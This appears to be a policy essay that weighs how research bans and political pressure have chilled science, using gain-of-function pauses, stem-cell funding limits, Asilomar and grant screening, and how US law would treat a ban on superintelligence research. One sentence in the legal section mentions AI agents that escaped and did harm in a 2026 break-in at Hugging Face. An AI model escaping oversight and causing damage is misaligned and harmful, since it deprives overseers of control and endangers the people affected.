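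Stem-cell researchers could also switch to animal or adult cells. If many had done so, the US share of research on those cells should have risen, but it slipped from 2003 onward. The dispute may have discouraged researchers from working on stem cells altogether, or the decline may reflect the growth of science abroad, since the US share of RNA interference research also fell in later years.

The policy had a moral aim, which was to keep taxpayers from supporting the destruction of embryos, so it offers no evidence about safety.

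### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

The rules on dangerous pathogens did have a safety aim. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* traces them to a 1996 law that told the US health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, Congress restricted who could access the listed agents and tightened oversight of laboratories. Unlike the stem-cell policy, these laws carry criminal penalties and apply regardless of who funds the research.

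The laws left the experiments legal but made them harder to do. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the rules, cites a warning by the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the laws might hinder work on vaccines and treatments and so leave people more vulnerable.

In 2010, Dias and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola, which the rules covered, with research on Klebsiella pneumoniae, a common hospital bacterium that they did not. The numbers of papers and researchers on anthrax and Ebola both rose after 2002, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much as before. Authors also left anthrax and Ebola research faster than they left Klebsiella research.

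The rules probably caused only part of the extra cost. Biodefence budgets grew enormously after the anthrax letters, and a field whose funding suddenly grows usually produces less per dollar, partly because it has to build laboratories and train people first. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how government agencies that worked with these pathogens also added to the burden by creating their own, stricter programmes on top of the federal rules.

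Congress was trying to stop theft and misuse, so any legitimate research the rules prevented was an unintended loss. Anyone who counted only papers would have missed this loss, because the new funding more than made up for the lost efficiency.

The safety gain is almost impossible to measure because such attacks are so rare. If a serious attack happened once every 30 years on average, there would be about a 71% chance of a decade without one even if the rules did nothing.

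### The 2014 pause on virus experiments

Gain-of-function research changes a microbe to give it a new ability, such as spreading more easily. In 2012 two teams gave H5N1 bird flu the ability to pass between ferrets through the air, and the resulting alarm led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). The US government went further in October 2014, pausing funding for certain types of gain-of-function research after a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*.

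The pause stopped new federal funding for projects that, in the words of the U.S. government announcement, "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH first identified 18 projects and asked their leaders to assess whether the pause applied, according to a question-and-answer sheet from ASPR, the health department's emergency-preparedness office.

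The number of affected projects later rose to 21, and NIH eventually allowed 10 of them, nearly half, to go ahead. Some of the exempted work adapted the MERS virus to mice. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so scientists needed an adapted virus to test drugs and vaccines. The definition covered this work because the adaptation makes the virus more dangerous to a mammal, even though that mammal is a mouse.

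For two of the projects that stopped, the funding agency redirected the money to other research within the same grants, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*. The laboratories lost those experiments but kept their budgets, so they could have published as much as before.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a special group then reviewed risky proposals case by case. By 2024 it had reviewed only four projects, two of them left over from the pause. The small number could mean that the definition had become suitably narrow or that virologists had stopped proposing such experiments, and the list of reviewed projects doesn't show which.

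The number of lives the pause saved depends on a probability that nobody knows. The pause stopped eleven projects for three years, a total of 33 project-years. If each project-year had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the pause saved 330,000 lives on average. If the chance was one in a million, the pause saved 330 lives on average.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 funding ban

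President Donald Trump's order of May 2025 covered far more than three kinds of virus. NIH ended its support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. It also suspended funding for other research that met the order's definition.

By July it had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 for tuberculosis research. Officials had flagged 12 of these under a clause about making a microbe resistant to treatment. The group says most of the suspended studies used standard methods to learn how tuberculosis resists drugs or evades the immune system, and that some tried to weaken the bacterium.

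Treatment Action Group says that NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overrode agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to a list of research to halt, though the experts considered them safe. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted, NIH said instead that staff had "inappropriately" shortened a list they should have submitted in full for a temporary pause. In both accounts, the specialists wanted a shorter list. Memoli also flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Those grants continued, but their holders had reason to worry.

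The dispute is partly about how much research the clause covers. A biologist who exposes tuberculosis bacteria to a new drug and studies the survivors may well be producing resistant bacteria, so the clause's wording can fit the experiment even if it poses little danger to the public.

The suspensions were supposed to last until a new policy replaced them. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH and wanted strict limits, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the White House to miss its deadline. The policy finally appeared in July 2026. In September, 虎嗅网's translation of a Science article, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that 40 projects were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. A few of the projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. A pause of more than a year could be as bad as a permanent ban for a doctoral student whose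 thesis depended on one of these grants.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work on any biological agent that passes a two-part test:

- The work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or reviving an extinct one.
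- The work could have "significant negative societal consequences".

If it is unclear whether work meets the test, it goes to an independent review body, which should answer within 90 days if practicable. This resembles an advance ruling, though the body only makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The policy also drops the earlier lists of named pathogens, which were quick to check but could miss new dangers, and asks scientists to judge the risk themselves.

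The penalties give researchers a strong reason to stay well away from the limit. A researcher who fails to recognise and report that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Their university can lose its funding too, so its lawyers have a reason to be more cautious than the researcher.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research could be "too permissive" or "too restrictive" (Science, excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought their purpose was to chill research on infectious diseases in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that stopping such broad categories of work would weaken the response to future outbreaks. These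 are informed predictions, but nobody has yet counted how many scientists changed topic.

The government argues that some experiments endanger Americans and should not happen anywhere. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such work. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. But scientists often have to learn how a microbe resists drugs before anyone can develop a product against it.

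The ban on creating mirror organisms is an unusually close parallel to a superintelligence ban. These hypothetical microbes, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, might threaten every living thing. Nobody has made one, and scientists disagree about whether it is too early for a ban. Stopping this work disrupts little research at present because few laboratories were trying to do it. By contrast, the world's largest AI companies are trying to build superintelligence with methods that thousands of other researchers use.

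### The moratorium that scientists designed

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They were most worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and about inserting DNA from cancer-causing viruses. The request had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied.

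About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger, but that a few of the riskiest experiments should stay off limits. NIH made rules like these a condition of its grants in 1976, began to relax them in 1978, and had exempted most ordinary experiments from special precautions by the early 1980s.

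The moratorium delayed most of the targeted work by only about seven months, though the precautions that followed caused further delays. They also affected research that turned out to be harmless. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene flew to a military laboratory in England because the American rules required maximum containment for human DNA. The company Genentech instead built the gene from chemicals, which the rules treated more leniently, and produced human insulin first.

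No study like that of Furman and colleagues seems to have measured the moratorium's effect on neighbouring fields. The safety gain is also unclear. Recombinant DNA has caused no known epidemic, but experience suggests that most of the experiments were not very dangerous. Nobody knew that in 1974, so the pause may still have been worth a few months' delay. The moratorium did not bind the Soviet Union, which was secretly starting to use the same methods to develop biological weapons.

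NIH could relax the rules because scientists learned more by doing the permitted experiments. In August 2026, it proposed replacing the old guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards but removes "red tape for low-risk research" (NIH, 2026).

### What carries over to AI

The biological cases suggest that a restriction would affect more than its target. In 2014, officials initially covered nearly twice as many virus projects as they ended up stopping, even though they could examine each project and did not want to stop medical research. An AI ban that depended on a similar judgement, such as whether a method "could lead to" superintelligence, would probably cover harmless projects too.

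The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI. American stem-cell research recovered because the restriction applied only to federal money. The Sanders–Casar bill would also forbid private funding, so an AI professor could not turn to a donor, and the penalty would be prison instead of a lost grant. The banned work could not legally recover, and researchers in nearby fields would have more to fear. The shortfall under a criminal ban could therefore exceed 59%.

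Restricting federal grants, however, would do little to stop superintelligence, because companies fund most frontier AI research. It would mainly affect universities, and the stem-cell results suggest that less wealthy ones would suffer most.

AI research would also be easier to move abroad than biology research. A virologist needs a high-security laboratory and a stem-cell biologist needs living cells, but an AI researcher can take code to another country on a laptop or rent computers there. Small experiments are easier to move than the largest training runs, which need thousands of scarce chips. A national ban could therefore drive away researchers who invent new methods while still preventing large runs at home.

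The 2026 biology policy treats designing a dangerous agent differently from making one. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if the software designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The funding ban applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government chose to monitor developments in AI in biology instead of banning funding. AI law would struggle to copy the distinction between designing and making, because biologists can study a dangerous design without making the agent, while an AI researcher who runs a training program has already made the model.

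Asilomar is the most attractive precedent, but the conditions were unusually good. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most relied on the same public funders, and no company yet had a product to lose. By contrast, when the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers in March 2023 to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, none is known to have stopped. Scientists could also lift the 1974 moratorium in stages because a careful laboratory could test the dangers on a small scale. If the danger in AI appears only in very capable models, small experiments may never show that a ban is safe to relax.

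### A study that would settle the question for AI

To measure a chilling effect in AI, economists would need one country to impose a restriction suddenly. They would have to track the banned research, lawful research that uses similar methods, and research in an unrelated field, both in that country and abroad.

Suppose a country bans decentralised training of large language models but not shared learning in robot teams. Before the ban, the country publishes 200 papers a year on robot teams, and the rest of the world publishes another 200. Surgical robotics, the comparison field, then grows by 10% everywhere, so without the ban each would be expected to publish 220 papers on robot teams. If the country publishes 150 and the rest of the world publishes 250, the country has lost 70 papers, or 32%. But 30 of them seem to have moved abroad, so the world has lost 40 of an expected 440, or 9%.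 Opponents of the ban would probably quote the 32% and supporters the 9%.

Papers alone would not be enough, because AI companies keep much of their work secret and scientists who drop a topic can publish just as much on a safer one. The economists would also need grant applications, hiring records and confidential interviews about which projects people abandoned and why.

Legislators usually debate a ban for months or years, so researchers may change their plans before it starts. An unexpected veto could help show whether they did. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, which suddenly removed the threat of that law. If developers had been holding back open models because of the bill, they should have released more in the following months than similar developers it would not have covered. But so few models were large enough for the bill to cover that the result might be mostly noise.

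A government could learn more by testing whether a ban's vagueness deters lawful research. Once the ban was in force, the government could offer binding advance rulings to a randomly chosen half of the laboratories with projects the ban might cover, and make the other half wait a year. If more of the first half continued with lawful work, uncertainty must have been deterring some of the second half. The experiment would need about 400 laboratories in each group to reliably detect a difference between 50% and 60% continuing. That is a lot for a field like multi-robot decision-making, but feasible for machine learning as a whole.

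## How vague threats change what researchers study

The biology restrictions applied to experiments that officials had at least tried to define. Researchers can also come under pressure when no rule covers their work, such as when politicians attack their subject or prosecutors charge their colleagues. An AI researcher who reads about a bill that may never pass is in a similar position.

### Economists and the flagged words

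In January 2025 the US government began screening research grants under President Trump's orders against diversity programmes and "gender ideology". Newspapers soon published lists of words that agencies were flagging. One list had 197 terms, including "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis", but also "bias", "status" and "barrier". The list was unofficial, and researchers did not automatically lose a grant for using a word on it. But by January 2026 the National Science Foundation had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants.

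In *Science under Threat* (2026), Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer used these events as a natural experiment, collecting 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists post working papers before journals review them, so a paper's date is close to when it was written. The government had no direct control over the papers' content, even when it had paid for the research.

The researchers had a language model classify each use of a flagged word by its context, because in economics "equity" often means shares and "bias" often means a statistical error. They counted the papers whose abstracts used a flagged word to discuss gender, race or the environment. They then compared US universities that get an above-median share of their research money from the federal government with universities that depend on it less.

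About one in eight US papers used a flagged word in this way. From 2025 the share fell by 2.7 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others, a drop of about a fifth. If the policy had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 40. A year-by-year comparison showed a relative drop of 2.5 points, which would appear by chance about one time in 20. Relative to British universities, the share fell by 3 points at the more dependent US universities but did not fall at the less dependent ones.

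Rohner and colleagues conclude that self-censorship may explain the fall better than cancelled grants. Only 18% of the US papers acknowledged any federal funding, and the fall remained when they left those papers out. Economists may have been thinking of future grants or trying to keep their university out of trouble. Administrators may also have pressured them. Accounting for whether universities had closed diversity offices or removed diversity language from their websites did not change the result, but this check would not capture private advice from a dean.

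The share of abstracts with any flagged word, whatever its context, did not fall, and the number of papers by economists at dependent universities did not clearly fall either. The main comparison classified each paper by where at least half its authors worked. When the researchers classified economists by their own university instead, the fall was only 1.2 points and could easily have been due to chance. Some economists may have taken sensitive projects to teams based at less dependent universities, where the share of such papers rose slightly, if anything. In that case, the 2.7-point fall would overstate the loss to economics as a whole.

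It is hard to tell how many economists changed their subject. Papers whose main question was gender, race or the environment account for 1.5 of the 2.7 points, which suggests that economists did more than delete stray words. But neither that part nor the remaining 1.2 points is statistically significant on its own. An author who kept the topic but removed every flagged word would also drop out of the count.

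Environmental economists may have avoided flagged words without changing what they studied. The list included "pollution" and "clean energy" but not "climate change". At the dependent universities, the flagged environmental words became rarer, while the share of papers about the environment hardly changed relative to the less dependent universities. The same check doesn't work for gender and race, because it is hard to write about women's wages, for example, without using the word "women".

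Dependence on federal money predicted the fall, but the total amount of money a university received did not. Men and women reacted about equally, as did junior and senior economists. Junior economists have more to lose, but they may also care more about these topics. The gap was wider in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. The screening continues, so nobody yet knows whether economists will return to these topics.

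### Health researchers whose grants were attacked

An older case more closely resembles a failed bill. In July 2003, US representative Patrick Toomey proposed an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The House rejected it by two votes. In October, a congressional aide mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and withdrew no money.

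Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the targeted researchers and then surveyed all 162. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from their proposals. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." NIH staff often recommended such changes.

In the sample, 24% changed more than their wording. This included 17% who had dropped a study or decided not to renew one, and 7% who had reframed their work. One researcher, for example, switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying married heterosexual couples. Kempner writes in the abstract that a quarter eliminated entire topics, but the detailed results support this only for the 17%. Four people changed careers because of the controversy, including one who left the country and one who left academic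 research.

The survey took place in 2006, more than two years after NIH had cleared the grants, so the reaction outlasted the formal threat. Researchers may still have been afraid, since 55% thought NIH was less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour because of the political climate. Few gave up on federal money, and all but eight had applied to NIH again. About a tenth said they felt proud to be on the list, and some became more determined to finish their work, though they too censored themselves.

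Kempner found no pattern by seniority, tenure or gender, though 82 people may be too few to show one. A bigger problem is that another 80 people didn't reply. About 14 of the 82 had dropped a study. If none of the 80 had, the true share would be 9% (14 of 162), and if all of them had, it would be 58%. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing replies could have biased the result in either direction. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena their answers, while eight were openly enthusiastic about the study.

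The survey also had no comparison group, and scientists often drop studies anyway. Respondents were explaining decisions they had made up to three years earlier. Kempner counted a change only if the researcher blamed the controversy for it, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove the controversy caused it.

### Scientists with ties to China

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage. Most of its academic cases concerned researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese ties on grant forms. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academics, including Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges against him a year later. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health was investigating hundreds of scientists over undisclosed foreign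 support.

Working with Chinese colleagues remained legal, but many scientists complained that officials had defined illegitimate exchange too broadly, according to *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026). For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

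Of the people who meant to avoid grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. This fits Schauer's theory closely, because they feared punishment for an honest error. Senior researchers, engineers and computer scientists were the most likely to want to avoid grants. Junior researchers were more likely to consider leaving.

These percentages are probably too high. The researchers ran the survey on behalf of an advocacy group and could not draw a random sample, and they warn that the likely biases all exaggerate the harm. Many more people consider leaving a country than actually leave. The investigations were also not respondents' only concern, since nearly as many said anti-Asian violence made them feel unsafe.

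Publication records don't rely on self-report. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared 35,140 US life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018, the first group's output of life-science papers fell by about 2% relative to the second, and citations to their papers fell by about 10%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) estimate that researchers in China who had American co-authors lost 6% of their yearly citations compared with those who had European ones.

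The decline in the United States was about the same at universities with and without publicly known investigations, so the pressure evidently reached people who weren't being investigated. Jia and colleagues found no significant difference by career stage, but everyone in their sample already had an international record. Not all of the loss was due to fear. Some of the 12 scientists they interviewed had lost grants, and several had relied on laboratories, equipment or students in China. Citations may have dropped because the papers were weaker or because other scientists avoided citing them.

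Several of the interviewed scientists had also changed research direction. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured such changes by comparing the journals a scientist cites with those cited in that scientist's earlier papers. They scored the difference from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). They compared 6,926 scientists who had Chinese collaborators with 13,685 similar scientists who did not.

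From 2019, the first group moved 0.010 further from their old topics than the second, on a measure where the average score was about 0.5. The difference is statistically clear but small. It could mean that everyone in the first group drifted very slightly, or that one scientist in 50 moved by an extra 0.5 and the rest carried on as before. Part of it may reflect a change of co-authors rather than of subject, because someone who loses a Chinese co-author also loses the journals that the co-author used to cite.

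The scientists with Chinese ties also received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others. Those who changed topic lost less on average, but changing topic did not clearly protect early-career scientists, scientists of Asian descent or people in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology.

We can't tell whether these effects outlasted the threat, because the threat never clearly stopped. The Justice Department formally ended the programme on 23 February 2022, as *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* recounts, but funding agencies kept investigating. Six years into NIH's inquiries, its director acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*. Li and colleagues' data run to 2023, but their main estimate pools all years from 2019, so it doesn't show whether anyone returned to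 a subject they had dropped.

### Why abandoned work is hard to count

A project that nobody starts leaves no paper, grant or patent to count. Counting how often a subject appears in the written record is also unreliable, because frightened researchers remove telling words from what they write. Kempner could not use NIH's public database to check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen, because so many applicants had removed the relevant search terms.

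The problem was much bigger in 2025, when NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" removed from grants that did not support diversity activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 5,461 continuing grants whose summaries contained a flagged term. Within a year, 39.7% of the summaries no longer contained any flagged terms, compared with 0.08% the year before. NIH had asked for the edits, so the changes were not purely self-censorship.

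NIH measures its spending on minority health with software that scans these summaries. Projects whose summaries stopped naming a racial or ethnic group kept their funding, but only 16% were still counted in the minority-health total, compared with 99% of projects whose summaries didn't change. Anyone who relied on the total would have overestimated how much of the research had ended.

Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named the group. The stated aims had changed in 49 of them, and only the wording had changed in 20. Even a change in the stated aims doesn't prove that the scientists did anything different. Among medical trials linked to grants that had dropped the name of a population, 4.5% stopped early, compared with 2.5% of those linked to grants with unchanged summaries, though the difference could be due to chance.

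Careful wording did not protect everyone. NIH at some point terminated 47% of grants that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 5% of all grants, though it may since have reinstated most of them. The number of flagged words explained little of this gap. Xie, Zhang and Wang infer that officials were targeting the subject itself, which an applicant cannot remove by rewording a proposal.

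Comparing two groups can also hide a chilling effect if both are affected. Among scientists of Asian descent, Li and colleagues found no significant difference in topic changes between those with Chinese collaborators and those without. They suspect that both groups were moving away from risky subjects.

All these studies also leave out people who had not yet built a career. The researchers Kempner studied had each won an NIH grant, and the China studies covered only researchers with a record of publications. A student who read about Gang Chen's arrest and chose a different subject would not appear in any of them. Threats may deter such students most easily, because they have the least to abandon.

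### What this implies for an AI ban that has not passed

Kempner's study is the best evidence that a proposal can change research even if it fails. But the researchers in that study had seen their own names on a list. The Sanders–Casar bill names no scientists, and a roboticist may reasonably think nobody in Congress has them in mind. In the other cases, the government was already cancelling grants or arresting people, so those cases are better evidence about a ban in force than about a proposed one.

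In October 2024, the minority staff of a US Senate committee published a very similar word list but had no power to enforce it. Rohner and colleagues saw no decline in 2024, and the decline began only after the government started screening grants. This suggests that a threat without enforcement does little, but the evidence is weak because economists had less than three months to react before the year ended.

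If AI researchers behave like the health researchers, their most common response to a serious bill will be to rename their projects. A group that works on automated AI research might describe it as software for managing experiments. This could help with a grant officer who searches for keywords, but not with a court, which would look at what the software does. Renaming would also make potentially dangerous projects harder to find.

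Renaming would also spoil attempts to measure the chill by counting papers on "self-improvement" or "swarms". Even if researchers described their work honestly, the field would need to be large. To detect a fall from 12% to 9.3% reliably, a comparison like the one in economics needs about 4,300 papers in each of four groups (threatened and unthreatened researchers, before and after), or roughly 17,000 in all. Few specialities within robotics publish that many in a few years. Economists were able to use Britain as a comparison because the American screening did not apply there, but Britain now has its own superintelligence bill.

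None of this research measures what the abandoned work was worth, so it can't show whether the loss would outweigh the benefits of a ban.

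## Legal protection for AI research in the United States and Europe

An AI researcher who fears a ban could drop the work, or continue and rely on the courts to protect it. In the United States, that protection depends mainly on whether the ban restricts what researchers do or what they publish. American courts let legislatures regulate dangerous activities fairly freely, but are very reluctant to let the government suppress a publication. European law explicitly protects scientific freedom, but also lets governments limit it for good reasons.

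### When a criminal law is too vague

The US Constitution forbids the government to imprison people without due process of law, and the Supreme Court reads this as barring vague criminal laws. A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets prosecutors decide largely as they like whom to charge.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that gave repeat offenders longer sentences if their earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The clause required judges to imagine a typical case of each crime and then guess how dangerous it was. A ban on any AI trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, might fail for a similar reason, since a judge would have to guess how a technology that doesn't exist might come about.

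But the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that depend on whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk. Legislators could probably make a vague AI ban constitutional by basing it on the danger of the particular system in each case, though a researcher still wouldn't know in advance whether a jury would find the system dangerous enough to be banned. Courts also usually reject a vagueness challenge from someone whose own conduct the law plainly covers, even if its application to other people is unclear.

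The rule against vague laws gives no protection against a ban that is clear but far too broad, and it can take a long time to help anyone. Congress passed the clause at issue in *Johnson* in 1986, and judges applied it for almost thirty years before the Court found it too vague.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government would have had to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

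Eight years later, a judge found that a magazine article met this test. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* from printing the technical parts of Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine said that any diligent person could find the same information. The government replied that some of it had never been published, and that even public facts could become dangerous when combined.

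The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The media lawyer James Goodale explained that month in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) that, under the government's theory, such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it and it did not come from the government. A physicist who worked out a weapon design alone at home would have created a secret. Publishing it would be a crime if the physicist had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help another country.

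Judge Robert Warren held that the statute was not vague, at least as it applied to Morland's article. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would not work. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left a basic step out of their equation for a chain reaction, an error that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

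Warren then reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The Federation of American Scientists urged the two sides to settle out of court and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, including recombinant DNA.

No higher court ruled on Warren's decision. Newspapers published the information, and the magazine argued that "the secret is out", as the court recorded in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* opinion (1979). The government gave up the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The order had delayed the article by about eight months but had not kept the information secret.

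### Whether AI research could meet the same test

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered what would happen if Congress treated some AI research as secret in the same way. They think this would be sound policy, and Scher helped draft the MIRI treaty, so their doubts about its legality deserve some weight. They concluded that a court would stop a publication only if the government had "hard evidence" of the danger. The government had such evidence in 1979 because everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI.

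The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives government lawyers more evidence of danger, because the escaped OpenAI agents did real harm. But a break-in at one company is far less serious than irreparable damage to a nation. It is also evidence about AI systems, while a prior restraint applies to a document. To block a paper on a new training method, the government would have to show that this particular paper would lead to disaster. Someone would have to obtain enough chips, use the method to train a dangerous model and then lose control of it. If each step has a 50% chance, the disaster has a 12.5% chance, which is far too low to say that publication would "surely" cause it.

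Warren did not really require certainty, though. He declared the government had met the test, but he found only that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster. He had solid evidence about the bomb but mostly conflicting expert opinion about the article. A judge who reasoned the same way about AI might block a paper over a 12.5% or even a 1% risk if human extinction seemed to be at stake. Mark and Scher are probably right about the test as the two justices wrote it, but a frightened judge might not apply it so strictly.

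The government might also need less evidence to punish people for sharing research than to block publication in advance. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a law against supporting terrorist groups, even though the law stopped a human-rights organisation from teaching two such groups how to resolve conflicts. The government didn't have to show that either group was about to attack the United States.

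A regulator would need Congress to authorize such rules. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher find no existing law that lets an agency classify AI research. They want Congress to grant that power and waive much of the normal rulemaking procedure. By their figures, the procedure's two White House reviews and public comment period can take seven months to a year. That is slow compared with AI progress, but it would give researchers time to learn about the planned rules and object to them.

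### The encryption case

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program less than four printed pages long. US export rules classed encryption software as a munition, so the State Department told him he would need a licence to export the program, as well as a set of instructions in English and his academic paper. Putting the program on the internet counted as exporting it, because foreigners could read it. Bernstein sued in February 1995, and a few months later the department conceded that he could publish the paper.

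Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show that the US export rules on encryption were absurd. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short code. Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption method. An AI law that banned one training method but allowed a close relative could have the same weakness.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", so the export licence requirement was a prior restraint on scientific expression. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline,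 and no court could review a refusal. The majority concluded that Bernstein and other scientists had "been effectively chilled". Peter Junger, a law professor, had testified that he censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules.

In the United States, a government can require a licence for speech if officials must decide quickly and a court can promptly review their decision. In some cases the government must also go to court and justify a refusal. Scher lists official review of AI papers before publication among ways to enforce a research ban, and such review would have to meet these standards. An office that answered researchers' questions without making them wait for its answer would probably not be a prior restraint.

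### Publishing a method and using it

The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought encryption code was "more like conduct than speech" because most people want it to keep their messages private and few ever read it. The majority answered that a text keeps its protection even if it also performs a function, but stressed that much software is not expressive.

This disagreement matters for AI because researchers publish several kinds of material. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write, read and teach, but not model weights, since nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect it in Bernstein, but the judges wrote that they expressed "no opinion" on object code. Courts may well treat weights as Mark and Scher predict, but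 Bernstein doesn't support that prediction.

The ruling is also no longer binding, because the court withdrew it later in 1999 to rehear the case. Other appeals courts have since agreed that code can be expressive, but judges have mostly upheld rules that target what software does. In 2008, for example, an Arizona judge refused to throw out charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions.

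Training a model is even less like speech, because it consists of running chips. The Supreme Court has also never recognised a general right to do experiments. The table shows the probable position under US law.

| Government action | Probable result in court |
|---|---|
| Limit the computation used in training | Upheld, as a rule about conduct |
| Forbid the release of model weights | Unsettled, but more likely upheld than a ban on papers |
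| Require a licence before publishing code | Upheld only with short deadlines and court review |
| Block a paper about a training method | Struck down unless the danger is extreme |
| Refuse to fund a research direction | Usually upheld |

A student could therefore have a strong right to explain a banned method but almost no right to try it. That might be enough for a historian of science, but probably not for most machine-learning researchers, who need to test methods.

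### The research exclusion in US export rules

Explaining controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even if it happens inside the United States. Without an exception, a professor might need a government licence to teach some foreign students. The fundamental-research exclusion removes this problem for most universities. It covers research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as long as the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons.

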